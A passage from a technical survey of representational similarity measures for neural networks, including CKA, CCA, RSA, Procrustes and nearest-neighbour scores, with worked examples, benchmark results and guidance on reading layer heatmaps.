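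Mean squared CCA is the same double sum without the λ weights, divided by the number of components. In the example, both layers have the components a/2 and b/2, which match perfectly. The weights are 4 and 4 in X but 400 and 4 in Y, so the direction of a contributes 4 × 400 = 1,600 to CKA's numerator and that of b contributes 4 × 4 = 16. CKA falls below 1 because the variance is split equally between the two directions in X but is nearly all in the direction of a in Y.

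The same weights make CKA insensitive to changes in small directions. If we replace b in layer Y with c = (1, −1, −1, 1), which is uncorrelated with both a and b, Y loses half of what X distinguishes. The average canonical correlation drops from 1 to 0.5, but CKA drops only from 0.714 to 0.707.

Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, found a large gap of this kind in a real model. They compared the activations for English sentences with those for their translations in a multilingual model that had extra normalisation steps. From the middle layer on, CKA was close to zero, but SVCCA and PWCCA were roughly 0.5 to 0.8. They suspect CKA's weights or its denominator but did not establish the cause. Since both sets of activations came from the same layer of one model, their columns already matched, so Del and Fishel proposed correlating each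 column with its counterpart and averaging the results. That score is not invariant to rotation, but a comparison of layers within one model may not need this invariance.

### Representational similarity analysis

RSA correlates the two layers' tables of distances, using each pair of inputs once:

$$\text{RSA}(X,Y) = \text{corr}\big(D^X_{ij},\; D^Y_{ij}\big)_{i<j}$$

The researcher chooses both the distance and the correlation. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) uses one minus the Pearson correlation between two activation vectors as the distance, and compares the distance tables using Spearman correlation, which depends only on the rank of each distance.

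These choices can change the score considerably. The square has four sides of length 2 and two diagonals of about 2.83. The rectangle has two sides of length 2, two of length 20, and two diagonals of about 20.1. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of distances is 0.87, because the diagonals are the longest distances in both. The Pearson correlation between the squared distances is only 0.51.

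The choice of distance also determines which differences between layers RSA ignores. Any rotation leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, but it can change correlation distances, because they are computed after subtracting each vector's average over its own dimensions, and a rotation can change that average. With thousands of dimensions, this usually matters little.

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes both RSA and CKA as ways of comparing XXᵀ with YYᵀ. The two give the same score if RSA uses squared Euclidean distances, subtracts the row and column means from each distance table, and compares whole tables by cosine similarity.

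### Fitting one layer to the other

Orthogonal Procrustes rotates or reflects X until it lies as close to Y as possible, then measures the distance that remains:

$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \|XQ - Y\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) note in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that the squared distance lies between 0 and 2 if one first centres both matrices and scales them to a Frobenius norm of 1. It is 0.45 for the square and the rectangle.

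CKA's numerator adds the squares of the singular values of XᵀY, while Procrustes adds the values themselves, so directions with small singular values have more influence on Procrustes. In the example, the singular values are 40 and 4. The direction of b contributes 4 of 44, or 9%, of the Procrustes term, but 1% of CKA's numerator.

Linear prediction allows any linear map B, including stretches and shears, and reports the share of variance it explains:

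$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_B \|X - YB\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}$$

The square and the rectangle predict each other perfectly, so R² is 1 in both directions. In general, the two directions can give different values. If Y contained only the column 10a, R² would be 1 for predicting Y from X but 0.5 for predicting X from Y.

When there are at least as many columns as inputs, the map usually fits perfectly whatever the layers contain. Kornblith and colleagues raised the same objection to CCA. Researchers therefore test the map on new inputs. Wu and Khosla, for example, fit it on one set of sentences and correlate its predictions with the real activations on another.

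### Mutual nearest neighbours

If N_X(i) stands for the k inputs closest to input i in layer X, the score that Wolfram and Schein used is

$$m_k(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_X(i) \cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

With k = 2, the square and the rectangle score 1, because each corner's two nearest neighbours are the adjacent corners in both shapes. With k = 1, the score depends on how the software breaks ties, since each corner of the square has two equally close neighbours. Four inputs are too few for the score to mean much. Each input has only three possible neighbours, so at k = 2 two unrelated layers would share two thirds of their nearest neighbours on average.

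A variant called Jaccard similarity divides by the number of inputs that appear in either set. If two layers share 7 of 10 neighbours, the formula above gives 0.7 and Jaccard gives 7/13, or 0.54. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines its score by the first formula but elsewhere describes it as intersection over union, which is Jaccard similarity, so readers should check which one a study computed.

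Huh and colleagues first tried CKA on vision and language models and found only a very weak trend towards agreement. They argue that CKA is too strict because it includes the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. To connect CKA with the nearest-neighbour score, they restricted CKA's sum to pairs of inputs that are among each other's k nearest neighbours in both layers. When k is as large as the sample, this is ordinary CKA. The trend became clearer as they lowered k.

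However, agreement about neighbours is not always higher than overall agreement. Wu and Khosla ranked all distances once, then gave extra weight to close pairs in the RSA correlation. Across 16 language models, the ordinary RSA correlation averaged about 0.53 on web text. When they kept only pairs within the nearest 0.5% of inputs in either model, it fell to about 0.10. Some of this drop is expected, because the same amount of noise lowers a correlation more when the distances span a narrower range. Huh and colleagues also measured something different, namely how agreement changes as models improve, while Wu and Khosla compared near and far pairs within the same models.

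### The invariances side by side

The table draws on the lists of invariances in Kornblith and colleagues' paper and Klabunde and colleagues' survey. "Scaling" means multiplying a whole matrix by one positive number.

| Score | Ignores rotation | Ignores scaling | Ignores any invertible linear map | Range | Square and rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Only if the retained subspace stays the same | 0 to 1 | 1 |
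| PWCCA | No | Yes | No | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Linear prediction of X from Y | Yes | Yes | For Y only | 0 to 1; can be negative on new inputs | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | 0 to 1 | 0.71 |
| Gaussian-kernel CKA | Yes | If σ is tied to the median distance | No | 0 to 1 | Depends on σ |
| RSA, Euclidean distance and Spearman | Yes | Yes | No | −1 to 1 | 0.87 |
| RSA, correlation distance and Spearman | No | Yes | No | −1 to 1 | Undefined with two columns |
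| Procrustes, squared and normalised | Yes | Yes | No | 0 (same) to 2 | 0.45 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, cosine | Yes | Yes | No | 0 to 1 | 1 (k = 2) |

After centring, adding the same vector to every row (a shift) also leaves every score in the table unchanged. Without centring, a shift changes which neighbours cosine similarity selects.

Scores with the same invariances can still disagree. In *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023) compared the last layers of models with about 7 billion parameters, using four scores that all ignore rotation and scaling. The average Spearman correlation between the scores' rankings of model pairs was 0.35 on a test of common-sense reasoning and 0.65 on programming prompts. They add that scores without a clear upper limit, such as unnormalised Procrustes, are hard to interpret,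 because if all pairs get about the same value, the models could be equally similar or equally dissimilar.

### Matching sublayers across ten transformers

Kornblith and colleagues proposed checking a similarity score on networks that have the same architecture but were trained from different random starts. When a layer from one network is compared with every layer of another, a good score should be highest for the layer at the same position.

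They ran it on ten small image networks and on ten transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. Each encoder had 12 sublayers, alternating between attention and feedforward steps, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time. The activation matrices had one row for each of 75,804 tokens, and so had far more rows than columns, which avoids the problem of too few inputs. They recorded activations at four points in each sublayer: after normalisation, after a learned rescaling of each dimension, after the attention or feedforward step, and after adding the result to the residual stream. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

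| Score | Image networks | Normalisation | Rescaling | Attention or feedforward | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean squared) | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA (mean squared) | 15.1 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear prediction | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| Gaussian-kernel CKA (σ = 0.4 × median distance) | 99.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |

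Linear CKA's near-perfect result comes from the image networks. In the transformers, all the scores did much better than guessing, but linear CKA was much less accurate than CCA on the residual stream, where most researchers now record. CKA with a Gaussian kernel was the most accurate there, but its accuracy fell to 76.2% when σ was 0.2 times the median distance and to 90.0% when σ was 0.8 times that distance.

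CCA's invariance hides the effect of rescaling each dimension. Rescaling is an invertible linear map, so CCA's accuracy is the same before and after it. CKA's results changed, and after rescaling they showed that attention sublayers resembled one another more than they resembled feedforward sublayers. The test measures how well a score identifies a layer's position, which is separate from whether the score tracks differences in what models do.

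### Estimating CKA from a sample

Researchers want to know how similar two layers are on text in general, but they compute the score on a sample. The ordinary CKA estimate is too high because its sums include the similarity of each input to itself. These values, on the diagonals of the two Gram matrices, are large even when the layers have nothing in common. For two unrelated matrices of independent random numbers, each with n inputs and d columns, ordinary linear CKA is about d/(n + d), or 0.67 with 2,048 inputs and 4,096 columns. Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which reduces the error.

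The debiased estimator sets the diagonals of both Gram matrices to zero, giving K̃ and L̃, and adjusts the centring to match (**1** is a column of ones):

$$\text{HSIC}_1(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\text{tr}(\tilde K \tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K \mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde L \mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K \tilde L\, \mathbf{1}\right]$$

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) expresses the correction as a different way of centring the tables. Putting HSIC₁ into all three places in the CKA formula gives debiased CKA, which can be slightly negative for unrelated layers. For the square and the rectangle, the correction lowers the score from 0.71 to 0.51. The drop is this large because four of the 16 entries in each Gram matrix are on the diagonal.

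Debiasing also makes it possible to compute CKA in small batches. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) did this in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* because the activations for a whole dataset did not fit easily in memory. They computed HSIC₁ for batches of 256 inputs and averaged each of the three terms over all batches before taking the ratio. They prove that this converges to the value for the full dataset. Averaging ordinary CKA scores over the same batches would greatly overstate similarity, since unrelated random matrices with 4,096 columns would score about 0.94 in each batch.

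Debiased CKA still has some bias. Its three terms are correct on average when the columns are fixed, but combining them in a ratio generally introduces bias. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for the squared Procrustes distance.

*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) analyses a further bias, which arises when the columns are themselves a sample. This matters most in neuroscience, where electrodes reach only a few cells. A researcher with access to a language model's weights can record every dimension, so the bias arises only if they treat those dimensions as a sample from a larger set.

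Xiong and colleagues study a distance that avoids the ratio:

$$\text{CKD}^2 = \text{HSIC}(K,K) + \text{HSIC}(L,L) - 2\,\text{HSIC}(K,L)$$

The measure has an unbiased estimator, and the bound on its error shrinks as researchers add inputs and columns, at a rate that does not depend on how complex the inputs are. The paper does not argue that the measure is better than CKA in general. A drawback for comparing layers is that it depends on scale. The residual stream usually grows with depth, so two layers that arrange the texts identically would still be far apart unless the researcher rescaled them first.

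### The cost of comparing every pair of layers

A model with L layers has L(L + 1)/2 pairs of layers, counting each layer with itself. That is 528 pairs for 32 layers and 3,240 for 80. The amount of computation needed to score every pair depends on the order of the calculations.

With 2,048 texts and 4,096 columns, computing YᵀX takes about 34 billion multiplications for each pair of layers. Computing a Gram matrix takes about 17 billion, but only once per layer. Once the matrices are centred and stored, comparing each pair takes only about 4 million. For a 32-layer model, this reduces the total number of multiplications by a factor of more than 30, and the 32 matrices take up about half a gigabyte. If every token is a row, it is better to use YᵀX or batches, because a Gram matrix for the 75,804 tokens in the translation test would need about 23 gigabytes.

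RSA and mutual nearest neighbours can also reuse one table per layer. Procrustes and CCA need a new matrix decomposition for each pair of layers, which is much slower at these widths. Kornblith and colleagues say one advantage of CKA is that it needs no decomposition.

CKA takes little compute, which makes large surveys practical. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, computed it for every pair of layers in 276 pairings of 23 models, on four datasets. They then had to reduce each grid of scores to one number. Averaging the whole grid gave a pair of Gemma models 0.106, while averaging each layer's best match gave them 0.288. With the first method, a model scores below 1 even against itself (0.92 for Phi-4), because the average includes pairs of layers at different depths.

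### Which scores researchers use in 2025 and 2026

Linear CKA is still the usual first choice for language models. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity scores, calls CKA one of the most commonly used, and Potter and colleagues say they chose it because it is popular. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 14 models with linear CKA, on the grounds that CKA ignores rotation and scale and so suits models of different widths. The paper checks the results with mutual nearest neighbours (k = 5) and SVCCA. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) also pairs linear CKA with SVCCA.

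Mutual nearest neighbours has become the main alternative since Huh and colleagues adopted it. Wolfram and Schein used it as their main score. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) uses a related score, which takes each input's nearest neighbour in one layer, finds that neighbour's rank in the other layer, and averages the ranks over all inputs. The paper rejects CKA on the grounds that earlier studies got very weak signals from it in high dimensions. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), CKA and RSA depend on the sizes of similarities or distances, which mutual nearest neighbours ignores.

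Some researchers now use both CKA and mutual nearest neighbours, and correct both for chance. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses debiased CKA as its main score and checks it against mutual nearest neighbours with k = 10, rescaled so that 0 is the overlap expected from a random ranking. Both scores put the model families in the same order of similarity.

RSA is common where researchers also work with human or brain data. Procrustes and linear prediction mostly serve as checks, as they do for Wu and Khosla. Potter and colleagues found the same trends with linear and Gaussian-kernel CKA, each in ordinary and debiased form. This is weaker support than agreement between different families of scores, because all four versions of CKA weight pairs of inputs in much the same way.

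## What similarity scores detect and what they miss

A similarity score can place layers in the right order and still fail to register the loss of information that a researcher cares about. In the four-input example, layer Y has the columns 10a and b, and a linear probe can recover both a and b perfectly. Suppose we delete b. Inputs 1 and 2 now have identical activations, and so do inputs 3 and 4, although b differs within each pair. A probe for b can only guess. Yet linear CKA between Y before and after the deletion is

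$$\text{CKA} = \frac{400^2}{\sqrt{400^2 + 4^2}\,\cdot\, 400} \approx 0.99995$$

Most other scores do no better. The normalised Procrustes distance is about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 2. The average canonical correlation stays at 1, because CCA compares only as many directions as the narrower matrix has. RSA with Euclidean distance and Spearman correlation falls to 0.87, but it also gave 0.87 for the square and the rectangle, which contain the same information. It therefore can't distinguish stretching from a loss of information.

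If b is noise, a similarity score should ignore it. Ignoring the small directions in real models is a problem only if they contain useful information.

### Deleting small directions from BERT

Ding and colleagues tested this on BERT base, which has 768 dimensions per layer. They deleted principal components from a layer's activations, starting with those of least variance, and measured how well a linear probe could still classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. They counted a deletion as detected by a score once the measured distance from the original layer exceeded the average distance between models trained from different random seeds. The table gives the results for the last layer, where the probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion and guessing gives 50%.

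| Score | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA registered the loss, only about 23 of the 768 components were left.

PWCCA looks best here, but it did badly when Ding and colleagues compared two BERT models that differed only in random seed. PWCCA placed layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer in its own model. CKA placed the two seventh layers closer to each other than to layers 4 and 10. Procrustes could tell layers apart once they were four or five positions away. Ding and colleagues suggest that random seeds add noise mainly in unimportant directions, to which CCA gives too much weight.

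Ding and colleagues had assumed that differences between seeds are unimportant, but one of their later tests showed that this is only partly true. The test used 100 copies of BERT, fine-tuned with different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on sentences designed to defeat a shortcut based on shared words. Ding and colleagues took the most accurate copy as a reference and checked whether copies with less similar activations also differed more from it in accuracy. The Spearman correlation was 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA, even though they had recorded the activations on ordinary sentences. So some of PWCCA's sensitivity to seeds reflected a real difference in behaviour.

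No score did well on the hardest test, in which both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds varied. The best correlations were 0.24 for accuracy on sentences with antonyms and 0.12 for accuracy on sentences that require reasoning about numbers.

### Moving a few inputs

CKA can also err in the other direction and report a large difference where little of consequence has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove a theorem about this. Take a centred activation matrix X and leave a subset S of its rows in place, where S makes up a share ρ of all inputs. Shift every other row by a distance c in one direction, and call the result X_c. As c grows,

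$$\text{CKA}(X, X_c) \;\to\; \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of } S\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{\text{PR}}, \qquad \text{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The λ_i are the variances of X along its principal components. PR, the participation ratio, measures effective dimension. It is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and d if the variance is equal in all d directions.

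The theorem holds because, when the shift is large enough, nearly all the variance in X_c lies along the line between the moved and unmoved rows. CKA then measures only how much of X's own variation separates those two groups of rows. The limit does not depend on the direction of the shift.

S can be a single input. After centring, only relative positions matter, so moving one point away from all the others is the same as moving all the others away from it. With 1,001 inputs, ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1/1,000. If the point's original length is average, the middle factor is 1, and if the participation ratio is 25, the last factor is 5. CKA then tends to 1/1,000 × 1 × 5 = 0.005, even though 1,000 of the 1,001 inputs have identical activations in both matrices.

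The point has to move a long way for this to happen. If it moves at right angles to all the data, CKA in this example is still about 0.7 when the shift is 14 times the typical length of a row, and falls to about 0.1 when the shift is 45 times. Ordinary variation between texts would rarely move a point that far, but a massive activation in only one text's row could.

Moving a whole group of activations lowers CKA with a much smaller shift and can leave a classifier's decisions unchanged. Davari and colleagues recorded the last hidden layer of an image network for 10,000 pictures and fitted a linear classifier to the classes. They then moved one class without crossing any of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered activations fell to nearly 0, but a single linear classifier still labelled more than 90% of the pictures correctly in both.

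Moving one group of points can lower CKA even with a Gaussian kernel. In a test with artificial points drawn from two cubes, linear CKA fell below 0.2 when one cube was moved, and so did Gaussian CKA with the kernel width σ set to the median distance between points. With σ at 0.2 times the median, the score did not change, but in Kornblith and colleagues' test, CKA with a kernel this narrow was much less accurate at matching transformer sublayers.

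Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, repeated the two-cube test with versions of CKA that count only each input's nearest neighbours. These scores stayed high and steady as the cubes moved apart because they don't measure the distance between clusters. This is a disadvantage if that distance changes between two layers.

Davari and colleagues point out that the next layer can ignore a shift at right angles to its weights. In a transformer, though, a large shift would make the Norm step shrink everything else in the moved vectors.

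### Changing the scores and keeping the behaviour

Davari and colleagues also tried to change a network's CKA scores directly. They started with a small image network that classified 85.9% of pictures in the CIFAR-10 dataset correctly, then trained it further to reproduce its original outputs and match a grid of CKA scores they had chosen. Accuracy was 85.5% when they raised the similarity between all pairs of layers and 85.4% when they lowered it. They could also make the grid resemble a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot while keeping accuracy at 85.3% or higher. Results were similar with a Gaussian kernel, except that lowering all the similarities reduced accuracy to 84.3%.

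The researchers had not specified how the network should change its scores. Their plot of the last hidden layer of the network with raised similarities showed that training had moved part of one class away from everything else, much as in their theorem.

High scores can also mislead. The researchers compared a network trained on correct labels with one trained to memorise random labels and an untrained one. CKA was high between their early layers, although the image filters in those layers looked completely different and were not equally useful for classification.

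These experiments show that neither CKA nor behaviour determines the other. They don't show how often ordinary training produces models where the two disagree. Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter the transformations they studied, but they advise particular caution with downloaded models whose training is unknown.

### Benchmarks with a known answer

To rank similarity scores, a researcher needs pairs of models whose true similarity is known. For two of its six tests, *ReSi* uses differences in the models' outputs as the reference. It trains ten models that differ only in their random seed, then checks whether pairs with less similar activations also differ more in accuracy or in their predictions on individual inputs.

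The other four tests rely on how the models were made. In one, the researchers train groups of five models, with a different fixed share of random labels for each group. A good similarity score should be higher for two models from the same group than for two from different groups. Two other tests work the same way, but the groups differ in how reliably a planted clue indicates the answer, or in how much the researchers altered the training texts. The last test compares layers within a single model, where similarity should fall as the layers get further apart.

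The benchmark applies 24 scores to image, graph and language models. The language models are BERT, its variant ALBERT and SmolLM2, a text generator with 1.7 billion parameters. The table gives selected results for BERT on film-review sentences. The first two columns and the last show Spearman correlations. The other columns show areas under a precision-recall curve, which reach 1 when the score separates the groups perfectly. Higher values are better in every column.

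| Score | Accuracy | Predictions | Random labels | Planted clue | Altered texts | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Distance correlation | −0.10 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Aligned cosine | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
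| Nearest neighbours (Jaccard) | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Distance correlation compares two centred tables of distances between inputs. Aligned cosine rotates one layer onto the other and averages the cosine similarity of matching rows.

No similarity score is best for every type of model and test. Across all the language models, datasets and tests, linear CKA has the best median rank, followed by distance correlation, but it does not come first on any of the six tests in this BERT example. CKA ranks eighth for image models, where Jaccard similarity does best, and eleventh for graph models.

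The last column matters most for comparing layers, but the common scores barely differ on it. PWCCA orders BERT's layers perfectly but gets the differences in predictions backwards, so a smooth decline in similarity with depth is weak evidence that a score responds to the model's behavior. The other five tests use only the last hidden layer, so they do not show how the scores behave in middle layers.

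The tests based on predictions assume that models with different outputs should have different activations. *ReSi* applies this assumption to whole models, and it may not hold for individual inputs. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) compared image models separately on pictures where their predictions agreed and pictures where they disagreed. The scores that compare all inputs at once were higher on the pictures where the models disagreed.

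In October 2025, Islam and colleagues reran part of the benchmark with their neighbour-based version of CKA. Ordinary CKA still clearly did best for BERT and ALBERT, while the neighbour-based version did best on images.

In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) got better results by comparing several layers at once. They turn each layer's Gram matrix into a matrix of probabilities for stepping from one input to another, multiply the matrices of several layers, and compute CKA or distance correlation on the products. This gives more weight to pairs of inputs that are similar in several layers. The table gives the scores' correlations with differences between models on film-review sentences.

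| Score | BERT, accuracy | BERT, predictions | SmolLM2, accuracy | SmolLM2, predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Distance correlation | −0.10 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours (Jaccard) | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Multi-layer CKA | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Multi-layer distance correlation | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

The multi-layer scores are the best of those tested in three of the four columns, but on BERT's predictions they do worse than plain CKA. On the two hardest tests from Ding and colleagues, multi-layer CKA raised the best rank correlation from 0.24 to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for numbers.

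The improvement is less certain for two reasons. First, Khandait and Gerken could choose which layers to use for the new scores, a choice they didn't have with the old ones. They used layers spread across the model for the accuracy tests and the deepest layers for the prediction tests. Second, each correlation in the table is calculated from 45 pairs drawn from only ten models. The gap between 0.52 and 0.74 may well be real, but smaller ones could easily be noise. A score's rank can also depend on the model. Jaccard similarity did better than CKA on BERT's predictions and much worse on SmolLM2's.

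### What agreement between language models depends on

A researcher needs to know which properties of the texts produce a given similarity value, as well as how the scores rank on a benchmark. Wu and Khosla examined these properties for their 16 language models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, mostly at the second-to-last layer.

They found low agreement among the closest web sentences (about 0.10, against 0.53 overall), and it rose only to 0.31 when they included each sentence's nearest 20%. The method doesn't force agreement to be lower for close pairs. In a simulation that kept the arrangement within each cluster but rearranged the clusters, agreement was 1.00 for close neighbours and 0.14 overall. Two language models can therefore agree on which sentences belong to different topics while largely disagreeing about which of two similar sentences is closer to a third.

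Closeness in activations is different from closeness in meaning. Wu and Khosla also built groups of 50 sentences that share one property. RSA was 0.50 within groups of paraphrases, about the same as the 0.48 for unrelated sentences. It was only 0.33 within groups of sentences that share a grammatical form but use different words.

They then correlated model A's distances between the original sentences with model B's distances from each original sentence to altered versions of the others. If the correlation drops, the alteration has removed something the agreement depended on.

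Changing negation, for example by replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle" with "A person is riding the bicycle", reduced the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping who did what to whom, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", made almost no difference. Reversing the order of two sentences or changing the structure of an embedded clause also had almost no effect. Procrustes and linear prediction gave the same pattern.

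The models may still encode who advised whom. The swap probably moves a sentence's representation only slightly compared with its distance from sentences about other subjects, and RSA over a varied set of sentences depends on those larger distances. As with column b, the information may lie in a direction that contributes little to the score. The comparison with negation is also uneven, because the role swap keeps exactly the same words while the negated sentence has a different subject. Wu and Khosla reply that the effect of negation grows through the middle layers, which suggests that it involves more than the changed word.

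Paraphrasing and shuffling had clearer effects. Paraphrasing the sentences for one model reduced the correlation only from 0.47 to 0.44, while shuffling their words reduced it to 0.22. In the first layer, however, shuffled sentences matched the originals nearly as well as intact ones did, and better than paraphrases did. In deeper layers, paraphrases matched better and shuffled sentences worse. The same RSA value can therefore reflect mostly shared vocabulary at an early layer and something closer to shared meaning at a later one.

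When both models received the same shuffled lists of invented words, their RSA correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.38 for lists of real words. An RSA correlation of 0.3 between two models is therefore not evidence that they represent meaning similarly.

### What a score implies about readable information

The scores may disagree because they measure different things. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, make this idea precise by expressing several scores as comparisons between linear readouts.

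Suppose z is a target with one number per input, such as a sentiment rating. For layer X, they choose the weights w that maximise

$$\frac{1}{n}z^\top Xw - \frac{1}{2}w^\top G_X\, w$$

The first part rewards an output Xw that resembles the target, and the second is a penalty set by the matrix G_X. They do the same for layer Y, which gives weights v, and take the inner product of the two outputs. It is large if the two layers produce similar outputs for that target. Averaged over random targets whose values are uncorrelated and have equal variance, it becomes

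$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle Xw, Yv\rangle = \text{tr}(K_X K_Y), \qquad K_X = \frac{1}{n} X G_X^{-1} X^\top$$

The penalty determines which score this is. If G_X is the identity matrix, it penalizes large weights, and dividing by each layer's score with itself gives linear CKA. If G_X is the covariance matrix of X, it penalizes large outputs rather than large weights, which gives the mean squared CCA correlation for layers of equal width. Adding a multiple of the identity to the covariance gives ridge regression, which is a standard way to fit a probe, and also gives a less common score called GULP.

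In the four-input example, a readout of a from layer Y is 100 times as strong as a readout of b when large weights are costly, because b varies so little. CKA multiplies the outputs of the two layers, so b contributes 16 to a total of 160,016 when Y is compared with itself, and deleting b is nearly invisible. With the covariance as the penalty, the readouts of a and b are equally strong. Deleting b then lowers the normalised average from 1 to 1/√2, or 0.71. (The usual CCA score stays at 1 because it averages over only the one remaining direction.)

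Both values are valid. CKA is appropriate if the rest of the model cannot easily use faint directions, and the covariance penalty is if later weights can easily amplify them. We cannot tell from a similarity score which is true of a particular model.

An average over random targets can also hide a failure on the one target that matters. Harvey and colleagues therefore define a best-case version, which uses the target on which the two readouts agree most, and a worst-case version, which uses the one on which they agree least. The worst case is of little use if every target is allowed. Because the columns are centred, a target with the same value for every input always scores 0, so even two identical layers have a worst case of 0. A researcher would have to limit the targets to properties of interest, and Harvey and colleagues suggest studying such fixed sets in future work.

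They also prove how Procrustes relates to readouts. Let P be the Procrustes distance after transforming each layer according to its penalty and scaling K_X and K_Y so that their diagonals sum to 1. Let D² be the average squared distance between the two readouts, and R the participation ratio of K_X − K_Y. Then

$$\frac{P^4}{R} \;\le\; D^2 \;\le\; \frac{4P^2 - P^4}{R}$$

A small Procrustes distance guarantees that the readouts are close on average, but they can also be close on average when the distance is large. At the largest possible Procrustes distance, √2, D equals 2/√R, which is 1.41 when R is at its minimum of 2 but only 0.2 when R is 100. Two layers that differ a little in many directions can therefore be far apart by Procrustes distance even though most linear probes give similar outputs on both.

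Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, score the similarity of two layers by the share of one layer's variance that the best allowed map from the other can explain. The researcher chooses which kinds of map to allow. The score is computed in both directions, and the lower value is kept. Allowing more maps can only raise the score, so layers that look different when only rotations are allowed may look the same when any linear map is allowed. In image networks, the score for rotation plus scaling closely tracked CKA (R² = 0.94) and RSA (R² = 0.91), and tracked SVCCA less closely (R² = 0.65).

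They also prove that if two layers can reconstruct each other perfectly with the allowed maps, they are equally useful for any task that depends only on the input. The results for BERT don't contradict this, because the proof requires perfect reconstruction. When b is deleted from layer Y, the remaining column still explains 99% of the original variance, but the missing 1% contained all the information a probe could use to predict b.

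Layers with low similarity can still support the same task equally well, and often did in Almudévar and Ortega's experiments, because a task needs only some of the information in a layer. They tested this by stitching, which means training a small map from a layer of one network into a second network, which then finishes the computation. Stitching often worked in only one direction. A layer's input can always replace its output, since the layer itself is the required map, but the output may have lost information that no map can restore. A symmetric score such as CKA cannot show which of two layers has lost information.

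Their experiments cover 58 image networks and no transformers. The close match between CKA and explained variance may not hold for language models, where a few dimensions with very large values can account for most of the variance.

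## Reading a heatmap of layer similarity

Researchers usually compute a similarity score for every pair of layers, plot the scores as a layer heatmap and look for patterns. The same pattern can have several causes, and the choice of colours can create or hide a pattern.

### Building the grid

In a heatmap of one model's layers, the cell in row i and column j shows the similarity of layers i and j. The diagonal cells compare each layer with itself, so they equal 1 for any model. If the score is symmetric, the cells above the diagonal repeat the ones below it. A heatmap of a 32-layer model therefore has 1,024 cells, but only 496 of them carry separate information.

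A heatmap comparing two models has one model's layers along each axis. It can be rectangular, it need not be symmetric, and no cell has to equal 1. A bright diagonal is therefore informative. In a heatmap of a single model, the diagonal is always bright because each layer is compared with itself, and the residual stream makes the cells beside it bright too.

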